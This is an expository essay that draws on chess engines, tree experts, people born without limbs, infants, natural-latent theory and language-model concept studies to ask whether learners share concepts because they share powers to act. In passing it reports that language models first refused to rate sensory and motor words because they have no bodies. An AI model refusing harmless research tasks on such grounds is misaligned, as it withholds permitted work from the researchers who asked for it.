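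Even two training runs of AlphaZero can produce different opening preferences. In one classic opening, many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random starting point. Two of the resulting networks gave about 90 per cent of their preference to the first reply, and the other two gave almost as much to the second. The concepts were more stable across runs. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report in a longer version of the study that the concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

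### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people might not have. They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, since those probably required knowledge the program had acquired late in training. In each position they compared AlphaZero's preferred continuation with a worse one from its search.

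They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal numbers. If z⁺ and z⁻ are those numbers at the same step of the better and the worse continuation, they looked for a v that uses as few of the numbers as possible and makes

v · z⁺ higher than v · z⁻ at every step.

Such a concept becomes more prominent when AlphaZero's plan goes well. They also allowed the reverse, for plans that work by preventing something.

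Most of the directions they found were of little use, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's test positions. They trained the earlier version on other positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it improved on the test positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the second, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived both filters. Calling these concepts "new" means that they are more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, and some players may already know them.

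Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
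|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept shows how unfamiliar they could be. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost. In the second puzzle, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two plans have in common. The grandmaster's score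 on this concept still rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

The evidence for learning is suggestive but limited. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If the examples had made no difference and rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would still be rises about 5 per cent of the time. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it less likely with players who already look for strange moves routinely.

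### What differs besides the moves

AlphaZero had much more practice than any person. It trained on about 4.1 billion positions, counting repeats, over a million steps of 4,096 positions each. Someone who studied one position every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day would need more than 1,900 years to see as many. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, and unlike people, it doesn't lose track of a continuation halfway through.

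AlphaZero also had no teachers. Beginners learn early not to trade a queen for a knight and a bishop, and Schut and colleagues suggest that such rules limit which ideas experts consider. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Its aim is also slightly different, because people can exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time, while AlphaZero learned to find the best move against itself. The study did not separate these causes.

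A comparison of AlphaZero with Stockfish gives more direct evidence that computation matters. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest from the real score. In all 12 of those where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being captured, so its scoring formula doesn't need to anticipate the capture. AlphaZero's search doesn't do this, so its network has to look ahead a little. AlphaZero's evaluation therefore needs a distinction that Stockfish can leave to its search, even though the two programs have the same moves and the same aim. Twelve positions are not many, but this was the first comparison the researchers tried.

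Go players have changed their style while their moves stayed the same. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures tension, which is how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension began to rise around 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019, after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a top professional. It is now close to the level in games between strong programs. AlphaGo can't be the whole cause because the rise began before it existed, though earlier Go programs may have contributed.

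Cerioli and colleagues attribute the small remaining gap to human working memory. Search depth is an unlikely explanation, because when they cut the search of the program KataGo from 1,000 simulations per move to 10, tension rose slightly, away from the human level. This result is compatible with the memory explanation, since a program doesn't forget part of the board when it searches less. Training without human habits could also account for the gap.

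### Does a longer plan count as a new action?

A defender of the repertoire hypothesis could object that a player's repertoire consists of the plans it can carry out, rather than its legal moves. Any player may sacrifice a queen, but the sacrifice is only useful to one who can work out the next several moves. A player who searches further therefore has, in effect, a larger repertoire. The objection has some merit, since the skills of Konidaris and colleagues' robot determined which symbols it needed, even though its motors stayed the same.

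The objection implies a prediction for cases where the deeper searcher can carry out every plan that the shallower one can. Their repertoires are then nested, so the deeper searcher's concepts should subdivide the shallower one's, unless the deeper searcher has too little room to keep both sets. Checking this on AlphaZero's concepts would first require working out which positions each concept groups together.

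If a player's repertoire includes any plan the player finds, then differences in memory, practice and teaching all count as differences in repertoire. The four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples, though they could presumably calculate no further than before. A defender of the hypothesis could say that the examples had enlarged their repertoire of plans. If their scores had stayed the same, the defender could have said that they lacked the search needed to use the concepts. The hypothesis would fit either result, so neither would support it.

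The hypothesis stays testable only if researchers list the plans before they look at anyone's concepts. For example, they could train copies of AlphaZero with equal practice but different limits on search, use those limits to predict which distinctions each network would need, and then probe the networks for those distinctions.

If the repertoire includes only the actions themselves, chess doesn't refute the hypothesis, which doesn't require agents with the same actions to have the same concepts. But chess weakens other evidence for it. When a machine with new powers also has more memory, practice and computing time than people, its unfamiliar categories could come from any of these differences.

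### Learning a concept without a word for it

The grandmasters' results suggest that people can learn a machine's category even if nobody can define it in existing terms. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as chess students learn from sets of puzzles on one theme. They could do this partly because they saw the whole board. In the two-bit example, however, the AI system discarded a bit that no teaching could recover. Teaching people a machine's concept may therefore be easier than finding a human concept in a machine that doesn't need it.

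The filters limit how far this conclusion extends. Schut and colleagues tested only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn, and taught them to some of the best players in the world. The concepts they discarded may have been useless or too specific to one position, but some could have been real concepts that are hard to teach.

An engine's ideas are hard to put into words. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave language models 100 chess puzzles with different kinds of help. Names of relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", usually helped little. Written descriptions of the engine's strategy helped more, but typically less than the engine's list of moves and replies. Descriptions seem to lose some of what makes a concept useful, and names seem to lose most of it.

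In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models why an engine preferred one move to another. The models often pointed to accidental details, such as a black pawn on a particular square. Press and Golubev tested each explanation by turning it into a small program and checking whether the program separated good from bad positions that the model had not seen. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1 per cent when asked directly, and 29.6 per cent when it first built up a stock of ideas tested on 200,000 positions. Many of the ideas that worked were familiar, such as having more material or both bishops. Fifteen titled players preferred the improved explanations in 60 per cent of 232 comparisons, with a confidence interval from 49 to 71 per cent. The study didn't test whether the explanations made anyone play better.

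Mathematics allows a similar comparison, since people and AI systems can use the same axioms and earlier theorems. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results human and AI proofs cite for the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, across different models and instructions. The models' shared training could explain this just as well as any difference in computing power could.

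Mathematicians have nevertheless been able to learn from AI proofs. After an AI system disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart, mathematicians simplified and extended the argument. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) describes the original proof as completely valid but says this work significantly improved it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts the view of the mathematicians Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers that understanding will now come after a proof rather than before it. Armstrong expected people to need some weeks to understand the AI proof under discussion. Terence Tao is less sure that understanding will keep pace. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he expects checking, explaining and absorbing AI results to become bottlenecks.

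## People with different jobs and different bodies

Chess players and chess engines can make the same moves but differ in memory, practice and computing power. Two people can differ in roughly the opposite way, with similar brains but different abilities to act. A parks worker fells trees, while a botanist only describes them, and a person born without arms has never swung a hammer. If people share concepts because they share powers of intervention, people who can do different things should have different concepts.

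### Three ways to sort trees

In 1997 Douglas Medin and colleagues asked three kinds of tree expert in the Chicago area to sort the names of local trees into groups of trees that belonged together. Taxonomists do research, consulting and teaching. Landscapers choose trees that will look good and need little care in a particular place. Parks maintenance workers plant, prune and treat trees, and remove damaged ones.

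The taxonomists' groups followed scientific classification closely. The maintenance workers also grouped trees largely by biological kind, though they gave different weight to visible features. The landscapers sorted mainly by use, with groups such as street trees, ornamental trees and weedy trees. These groups can cut across biological ones. For example, a landscaper might put the Norway maple, long a popular street tree, with a linden and leave out the silver maple, which tends to drop branches.

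The landscapers' categories fit the repertoire hypothesis well, but the maintenance workers' categories are harder to explain. Maintenance workers do more to trees physically than either of the other groups, yet they sorted trees more like botanists than the landscapers did. Perhaps their work gives them a reason to care about biological kinds, since Dutch elm disease, for example, kills elms and spares maples. But this explanation comes after the fact, because nobody had listed what each group could do and predicted its categories in advance.

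The researchers then asked about new properties, such as which other trees would catch a disease that affected a given tree. The taxonomists and maintenance workers reasoned from their own groups. The landscapers mostly set theirs aside and reasoned by biological kind, so they evidently had both sets of categories and used the one that suited the question. In the formal model, a new question changes the outcome Y, and therefore which grouping is useful, even though the person's powers stay the same.

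Expertise can also change which members of a category seem most typical. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees as examples of the category "tree". Novices favoured familiar trees, while experts favoured tall ones and gave low ratings to weedy ones. Neither group simply favoured the trees most similar to other trees. Both groups had the category, but the experts seemed to judge its members against an ideal.

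### Guessing how far a disease will spread

Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, gave the same three kinds of expert another problem about disease. The experts had to say which of two new diseases is likely to affect more other kinds of tree, one that affects white pines and weeping willows or one that affects white birches and river birches. Someone who reasons from classification will choose the first, because a disease that affects two very different trees can probably affect many others.

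The researchers had already given similar problems about mammals to students at the University of Michigan and to Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of Guatemala. For each group, they used its own sorting to decide which pair was more varied.

| Group | Subject | Chose the more varied pair |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan students | Mammals | 96% |
| Taxonomists | Trees | 86% |
| Landscapers | Trees | 71% |
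| Itza' Maya | Mammals | 35% |
| Maintenance workers | Trees | 27% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the last two groups reliably preferred the more similar pair. Almost all the maintenance workers chose the birches, often because birches catch diseases easily and cities plant a lot of them. The Itza' reasoned similarly. One woman thought that a disease of rats and mice would spread more easily than one of tapirs and squirrels. She explained that rats and mice live close together, while tapirs and squirrels had probably caught their disease from a bat.

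The Itza' could use varied samples when the problem called for them. When buying maize, they preferred to inspect cobs from two different bags rather than two from the same bag. Formal education didn't explain the differences among the tree experts either, since those with and without college degrees gave similar answers. Coley and colleagues suggest that the differences depend on how people learned about the subject. Maintenance workers learned mostly on the job, and the Itza' learned from the forest and from one another. People who learn this way act on trees and animals, but they also see much more of how diseases spread, and the study can't separate the effects of acting from those of observing.

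On another test, the Itza' and students at Northwestern University both expected a new property to hold throughout a category such as "trout" or "oak", but were much less willing to extend it to all fish or all trees. Yet the students knew very little about nature. In a survey that asked whether various names referred to trees, bushes, birds, fish and so on, Northwestern students got only 51 per cent right. They can't have learned that "oak" is an important category by handling oaks. Coley and colleagues think they learned this from language, since names such as "red oak" and "white oak" imply that oaks are a kind.

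### Bird experts and the Itza' Maya

A later study compared how US bird experts, US students and ordinary Itza' sorted and reasoned about birds from both North and Central America. All three sorted the birds in broadly similar ways, but the experts sorted them more like the Itza' than like the students. Only the students reasoned about new properties mainly from classification. The Itza' commonly reasoned from causes and ecology, and the experts used a mixture of methods.

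Expertise therefore brought people from different cultures closer together in how they think about birds. Their powers over birds probably contributed little to this similarity, since birdwatchers mostly look at birds, while the Itza' live partly by hunting. The result better fits the convergence hypothesis, which holds that people who pay close attention to the same part of the world come to divide it in similar ways. Songbirds were an exception, as the US and Itza' participants reasoned about them very differently. The researchers linked this to the birds' different roles in the two cultures.

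Popular classifications also resemble scientific ones, especially at the level of categories such as "oak" and "trout". In studies of Native American, Maya and other US groups, the two had an average correlation of about 0.75 at that level and about 0.5 when broader groupings were included. The structure of the living world seems to constrain the category "oak" more than the larger groups people put oaks in.

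### Recognising actions that one can't perform

Some psychologists have proposed that people understand an action by silently imitating it in their own motor system. If so, people's categories of action should depend directly on their own powers. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a 2021 review, describes a test involving people born without upper limbs. They can't imitate hand movements, so they should have trouble with any task that requires such imitation.

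Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments with five people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs. Despite some variability, these people could perceive, predict, understand and remember hand and arm actions as efficiently as others could. Like most people, they also saw a moving arm as slightly further along than it was, unless that position would be awkward for a human body. Researchers had taken this illusion as a sign that viewers draw on their own ability to move. *Body movement perception is shaped by both generic and actor-specific models*, a 2025 preprint, found the same illusion in two people born without arms and argues that perception does not depend only on a model of the viewer's own body.

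These people had not merged any of the actions tested, although by the formal model's reasoning, someone who can do less might need fewer categories. A likely reason is that categories of action also help people respond to what others do. Someone who can't throw a stone still needs to recognize when another person is about to throw one, so a list of the hand movements a person can make would not show all the categories that are useful to them.

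The results were less uniform when the researchers made the actions harder to see. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) added three people to the original five and compared them with 27 people with typical limbs.

- In ordinary videos, an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar. Participants saw 14 clips of each action, from the shortest to the longest, and tried to name the action after each one. The people born without upper limbs needed about as much of each video as the others did, with medians of 4.3 and 4.7 steps.
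- In a second set of videos, only 12 dots of light showed the positions of the actor's joints. The seven participants with legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm and hand actions, against 14 for the comparison group. For other actions, such as walking backwards, the medians were 18 and 17.
- When an actor mimed the same arm and hand actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised almost all of them.

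The eighth participant had neither arms nor legs and did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of dot display. This match between the missing limb and the difficult action is good evidence that the ability to move helps people recognize movements in unclear images. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that silently imitating a movement keeps it in mind for longer, which gives the viewer more time to identify it.

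A memory experiment supports this explanation. In *Impaired short-term memory for hand postures in individuals born without hands*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed people pictures of two hand postures and asked a few seconds later whether a third matched either of them. Seven people born without upper limbs did worse than 19 others, but they remembered abstract black-and-white patterns as well as the others did. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people whether pictures showed left or right hands. People born with one hand made more errors than two-handed people or people who had lost a hand later. Both tests required exact details of a hand's shape or position, which participants would not need to recognise somebody playing the guitar.

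Words for actions are closer to what most people mean by concepts. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) asked two people with severely reduced upper limbs to decide quickly whether verbs named concrete or abstract actions. One participant wrote with his feet but could not use a hammer or a saw. The researchers found no detectable advantage for verbs naming actions the participants had performed. However, a person may need to know very little about shovelling to judge that it is concrete, and a study of two people could have missed a small effect.

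### Tools, hands and feet in the brain

One part of the brain's visual system responds to both hands and tools, though they look nothing alike. It is strongly connected to areas that control tool use, so people might acquire this overlap by using their hands. Harvard Gazette's *How the brain handles tools* (2017) describes brain scans of five people born without hands, taken while they looked at pictures of hands, feet, tools and large objects. Four of the five showed the usual overlap. The researchers concluded that it is probably innate, and that personal experience plays a small part compared with evolution.

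But the participants had other relevant experience. Many people born without hands use tools with their feet, and all see other people use tools by hand. *Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part* distinguishes between some of these possibilities. Seven people born without hands and 18 others watched simple and complex tool use performed with a hand or a foot. In both groups, brain activity distinguished simple from complex tool use, whichever body part the actor used.

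A study announced by Georgetown University in August 2025 tested whether the parts of the brain that control movement are organised by type of action, such as reaching or using a tool, and not only by body part. The study found this organisation for tool use, including in people born without hands. Most primates rarely use tools, so the finding extends the principle beyond movements that people share with their evolutionary relatives.

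These brain studies make "repertoire" harder to define. A person who writes by foot and one who writes by hand have very different repertoires if the word means a list of muscle movements, but very similar ones if it means a list of results that a person can bring about. The second meaning fits the brain evidence better and is closer to the formal model, in which actions matter through their outcomes.

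### Infants who pick things up

Better evidence for the importance of acting comes from three-month-old infants, who can't yet grasp objects reliably. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave some infants Velcro-covered mittens, which let them pick up toys by touching them. The infants then repeatedly watched an adult reach for one of two toys. When the toys changed places, the infants looked longer if the adult reached for the other toy than if she reached to a new place for the same one, which suggests that they saw the reach as aimed at a particular toy. Infants who watched the adult before using the mittens did not show this difference.

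In 2014, Sarah Gerson and Woodward compared infants who used the mittens with infants who watched someone else use them, to address the possibility that the infants had simply become more interested in the toys. Only the infants who had acted showed the effect. But other researchers have disputed how reliable mitten training is, and Linda van den Berg and Gustaf Gredebäck argued in a 2021 review that its benefits were still uncertain.

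Later experiments showed that infants can understand reaching without the training. In 2019 Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke found that three-month-olds expected reaches to be efficient if they had seen the actor's touch make an object light up. In 2024 Brandone Woo, Liu and Spelke ran five experiments with 117 infants, also without mittens. After watching one person's reaches, three-month-olds could learn whether that person was aiming for an object or a place, though they did not assume in advance that it would be an object. Acting may therefore give infants a useful early guess about what reaching is for, but they can also learn this by watching.

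### Children who make machines work

Older children can form new categories based on what objects do. In 2000 Alison Gopnik and David Sobel showed children a machine that lit up and played music when an adult placed certain blocks on it. The adult called one of these blocks a "blicket". Three- and four-year-olds often gave the same name to other blocks that set off the machine, even if they looked different from the first. "Blicket" is a causal category in Chalupka and colleagues' sense, and the children learned it from somebody else's interventions.

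Children sometimes learn more from their own actions than from watching someone else's. In a 2010 study by Sobel and Sommerville, four-year-olds tried to work out how the parts of a toy affected one another. Those who acted on the toy before watching an adult were more accurate than those who watched first. Children who only repeated what they had seen did about as well as children who never touched the toy. Moving the parts was not enough, so the benefit seemed to come from discovering something.

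For younger children, it matters whether a person acts at all. In another 2010 study, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues showed children a block that slid into a base, after which a toy aeroplane lit up and spun. Four-year-olds readily pushed the block to make the plane spin. Two-year-olds generally did so only if they had seen a person move the block or heard someone describe the events in causal language. Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Gopnik found a similar pattern in 2012 with different machines. Two-year-olds learned from watching a person produce an effect, but not when the objects appeared to move by themselves.

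So intervention does seem to have a special role in early causal learning, but it doesn't have to be the child's own. The robots with chosen skills, by contrast, had to learn from their own actions because they had nobody to watch.

### Seasons and stars

Seasons can be useful categories for a farmer who cannot control them, because seeds planted in spring and seeds planted in autumn do not grow equally well. The formal model allows for this because it does not require agents to be able to produce the states they distinguish.

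Ancient Egyptians divided the year into three seasons: the Nile's flood, the growing of crops and the harvest. Many people in the tropics distinguish a wet season from a dry one. These divisions reflect both local nature and local work, so they support neither hypothesis over the other. A people who fished the Nile and grew no crops would be a better test. On the repertoire hypothesis, they might keep the flood as a season but have no reason to separate the growing season from the harvest.

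Stars are a harder case for the repertoire hypothesis. In 2022 Charles Kemp and colleagues compared the constellations of 27 cultures and found that many cultures picked out the same groups, including the Pleiades and the stars of Orion. A simple model that grouped bright stars lying close together reproduced many of these groups. Constellations are therefore less arbitrary than Darwin supposed when he wrote that the classification of living things is "not arbitrary like the grouping of stars in constellations", a remark Medin and Atran quote in *The Native Mind*. The agreement across cultures comes from human vision and the appearance of the sky. The stars in a constellation can be at very different distances and have no effect on one another, so these shared categories depend little on causes or on anybody's powers of intervention.

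People have used constellations to steer ships and time their planting, which gave them a practical reason to remember the groups. Astronomers' categories often have no such practical use. A century ago, astronomers were already sorting stars by the lines in their spectra and separating giants from dwarfs. These groups help astronomers infer how hot a star is and how long it will last, even though nobody has ever done anything to a star. New observing instruments made the categories possible. A defender of the repertoire hypothesis could reply that pointing a telescope is an action, and that the categories help astronomers predict what they will see. But if every act of looking counts as an action, differences in observation become differences in repertoire, and the two are no longer competing explanations.

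### Borrowed powers and inherited categories

The most important reply for the repertoire hypothesis is that people born without hands live among people with hands. They speak the same languages, share the same cultures and have most of the same goals. They can also ask somebody else to hammer in a nail. They may therefore adopt categories that are useful because other people have hands, much as a patient can learn the word "anaesthetic" without being able to anaesthetise anyone.

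This reply is convincing, so the limb studies don't refute every version of the hypothesis. But the reply shifts the claim from individuals to communities. A community whose members could all do something new might develop new categories and pass them on to people who never use the new power, as chemists did with isotopes. The concepts of one person with an unusual body are poor evidence for or against this version. Text alone may also transmit many of these categories, so language models are a useful further case.

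Evolution could also explain why some categories don't depend on a person's own actions. Atran, Estin and colleagues argue that people expect each basic kind of plant or animal to have an underlying nature, that this expectation is partly independent of their experience with it, and that it may be an evolved way of learning. Medin and Atran add that local wildlife and culture also shape what people learn. The brain's link between hands and tools may have evolved too. If using tools helped human ancestors survive, even people born without hands could have inherited the link.

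In that case, shared powers would still help to explain shared concepts, but those powers would have belonged to people's ancestors. The idea is plausible for hands and tools, where the same brain region is connected to areas that control action. It is less helpful for oaks and trout, because an evolved habit of looking for natural kinds could have come from the need to recognise food and danger as easily as from any power to change them. Nobody can rerun human evolution with different hands, so this version is also much harder to test than the claims about jobs and limbs.

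These findings contradict the strong claim that people share concepts mainly because they have the same powers of intervention. People recognise actions they have never performed, and astronomers classify stars they can't touch. The findings do support a weaker claim, that what people do affects which categories they use first, as with the landscapers, and that acting can make a category easier to learn or to apply when the evidence is poor. The claim about whole communities remains open, because none of the studies of jobs or bodies involved a group without access to the powers of the rest of humanity. The studies also cover a narrow range of abilities, since no participant could do anything to a tree, a bird or a tool that nobody else could do.

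## Language models: human-like categories learned from text

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of existing text. It has no body and can't change anything in the world during this training, so its powers of intervention differ from an ordinary person's far more than those of someone born without upper limbs do. If it still forms human categories, learners don't need the same powers of intervention to share them. The convergence hypothesis predicts this result, but the model may simply have picked up the categories of the people who wrote the text.

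### Information that survives at a distance

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, as he set it out in 2021, combines three claims. First, in most physical systems, only a small summary of what happens in one place makes a difference far away. Second, people's everyday concepts are mostly summaries of this kind. Third, a wide variety of learners will learn to use roughly the same ones.

In a closed room, collisions soon scramble the exact motions of the air molecules near the window, and nobody could work them out from the air by the door. The temperature can still be worked out, because it is the same in both places. Anyone using the air in one place to predict the air in the other therefore has a reason to track temperature and little reason to track finer detail.

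Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of this idea precise. A *latent* is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. It is a *natural latent* of several observations if it meets two conditions:

- Given its value, the observations are independent of one another.
- Each observation alone is enough to work out its value.

Suppose a machine prints tickets in pairs. Both tickets in a pair have the same colour, red or blue, which the machine picks at random. Each ticket also has its own random digit.

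| What a learner keeps | Does it make the tickets independent? | Does each ticket alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes, trivially |
| The colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and the first ticket's digit | Yes | No |

Only the colour meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the tickets but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent has to make the tickets independent. If Alice's latent is the colour, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out Alice's, whichever latent Bob uses. This is because the two tickets always match in colour, and two independent things can always match only if neither varies. Since Bob's latent makes the tickets independent, it must also fix their colour.

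Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use either whole ticket as his latent. So to be sure that her latent follows from his, Alice must choose something that each ticket reveals by itself.

Bob's categories can therefore subdivide Alice's, as "red with a 7" subdivides "red", but each must fall within a single one of hers. Nested repertoires produce the same relation, although here it comes from shared predictions.

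Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions that tolerate some error. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the results of the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first, compared with 1 bit for a single fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority side.

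### What the theorems assume

These theorems do not refer to actions, so they do not depend on what either agent can do. The agents only have to agree about the probabilities of two observations and about where one observation ends and the other begins.

A repertoire can still matter, because it can determine whether the assumptions hold. Suppose Bob can claim a prize whenever the first ticket's digit is even, but he can remember only one bit. He does best to remember whether the digit is even and forget the colour. His latent then no longer makes the tickets independent, so the theorem doesn't apply to him, and each of his two categories includes both red and blue cases.

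New tools can also change what counts as an observation. A chemist without Whifnium can tell that two samples from a bottle of argon share a temperature, but can learn nothing from them about A1 and A2. With Whifnium, the chemist can also learn the proportion of A1 from each sample if the bottle is well mixed. The natural latent, previously the temperature alone, is then the temperature together with that proportion, which divides the old category more finely.

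Some systems have no natural latent. For example, if one coin copies another nine times out of ten, neither coin reveals anything about the pair with certainty, yet the two are not independent. The theorems don't establish how many human concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell think temperature is one. They also expect systems with limited capacity to favour natural latents where these exist, but this is an intuition they haven't proved.

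### Must learners resemble one another?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners converge because they are alike, and that the world has little to do with it. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a tarantula won't form the concept "Bulgaria", however much it is exposed to Bulgarian history. A defender can exclude these cases by requiring similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, but the paper objects that this leaves very little of the claim that a wide variety of learners converge.

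Wentworth replied that only the surroundings have to be mostly the same, and that it would count against his view if generally capable systems failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed. Different senses make convergence harder, but a capable enough learner still converges. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He accepts that a system could do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take exponentially more computation. He also expects natural abstractions to be discrete, so he doesn't expect agents to use a continuous range of slightly different concepts.

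The infrared example helps his case less than it seems to, because people came to use the concept after they had built instruments that detect infrared and lamps that emit it. Their repertoire grew along with their understanding.

Neither side treats the available actions as a separate condition, but a reader who commented on the essay came close. The reader suggested that any environment has a few "levers" that control its long-term state, and that all agents with long-term goals will want to control them. If so, powers of intervention help produce convergence when agents can reach the same levers, but an AI system that could reach levers people can't would be an exception.

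Another reader put both players of the pixel game on one board. Each player then has to predict the other, so the one who cares about the top and bottom halves has a reason to learn "rim" and "centre" as well. A language model has a similar reason to learn human categories, since it has to predict what people write.

### Rating words without a body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, rated about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rating scales measured qualities not directly tied to the body, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense,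 and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. Each model completed the ratings four times.

GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.93 with the average human rating for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hands and arms. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 on the seven general scales and 0.57 on the sensory and motor ones. GPT-3.5's medians were 0.64 and 0.35.

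People also disagree with one another, more on some scales than on others. Xu, Peng and colleagues therefore checked, for every model on every scale, whether the model resembled individual people less than those people resembled each other.

| Type of scale | Comparisons in which the model did no worse than another person |
|---|---|
| General | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

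All six successes on the sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4. The researchers had far fewer pairs of people to compare on those scales. Small samples make a shortfall harder to detect, so they are unlikely to explain the pattern.

The repertoire hypothesis predicts that models will match humans worst on motor scales, but this result has other explanations. Xu, Peng and colleagues point out that people seldom describe movements in writing, so a model has less to learn from. The match was also poor on the sensory scales, which concern perception more than action. The models had at first refused to rate sensory and motor experience because they have no bodies, so the researchers changed the question to how much *human beings* experience each thing. A low score therefore shows that a model has learned less about human bodies, not that it sorts the world differently for its own purposes.

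Training on images seems to help. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not. The more closely a scale was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. GPT-4 also improved on touch, despite having no sense of touch. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a later study found that training a model on a sample of human ratings also substantially improves its sensory and motor ratings. A model may therefore be able to learn much of what is missing without having a body.

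### Sorting objects and describing ideas

Ratings give a model the human scale in advance. A less leading test is to have the model pick the odd one out of three objects. Whether two objects go together can depend on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when the third is wine.

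For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such choices from models, covering 1,854 objects. They used the choices to score each object on 66 dimensions, so that objects with similar scores tend to be those the model would pair. The dimensions were stable and interpretable, and they corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond strongly to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as similar to human ones in fundamental ways but "not identical". Xinhua (2025) reported that models that take images as well as text matched people's choices more consistently.

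The human choices for the same objects come from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only on text, a written description of each object and used the numbers inside the network to work out which objects it represented as similar. These similarities predicted 52.4 per cent of the human choices. Guessing would get 33 per cent, and people disagree so often that no method could get more than about 67 per cent, so the model achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over guessing. On a separate list of 999 word pairs, the similarities inside the model had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings.

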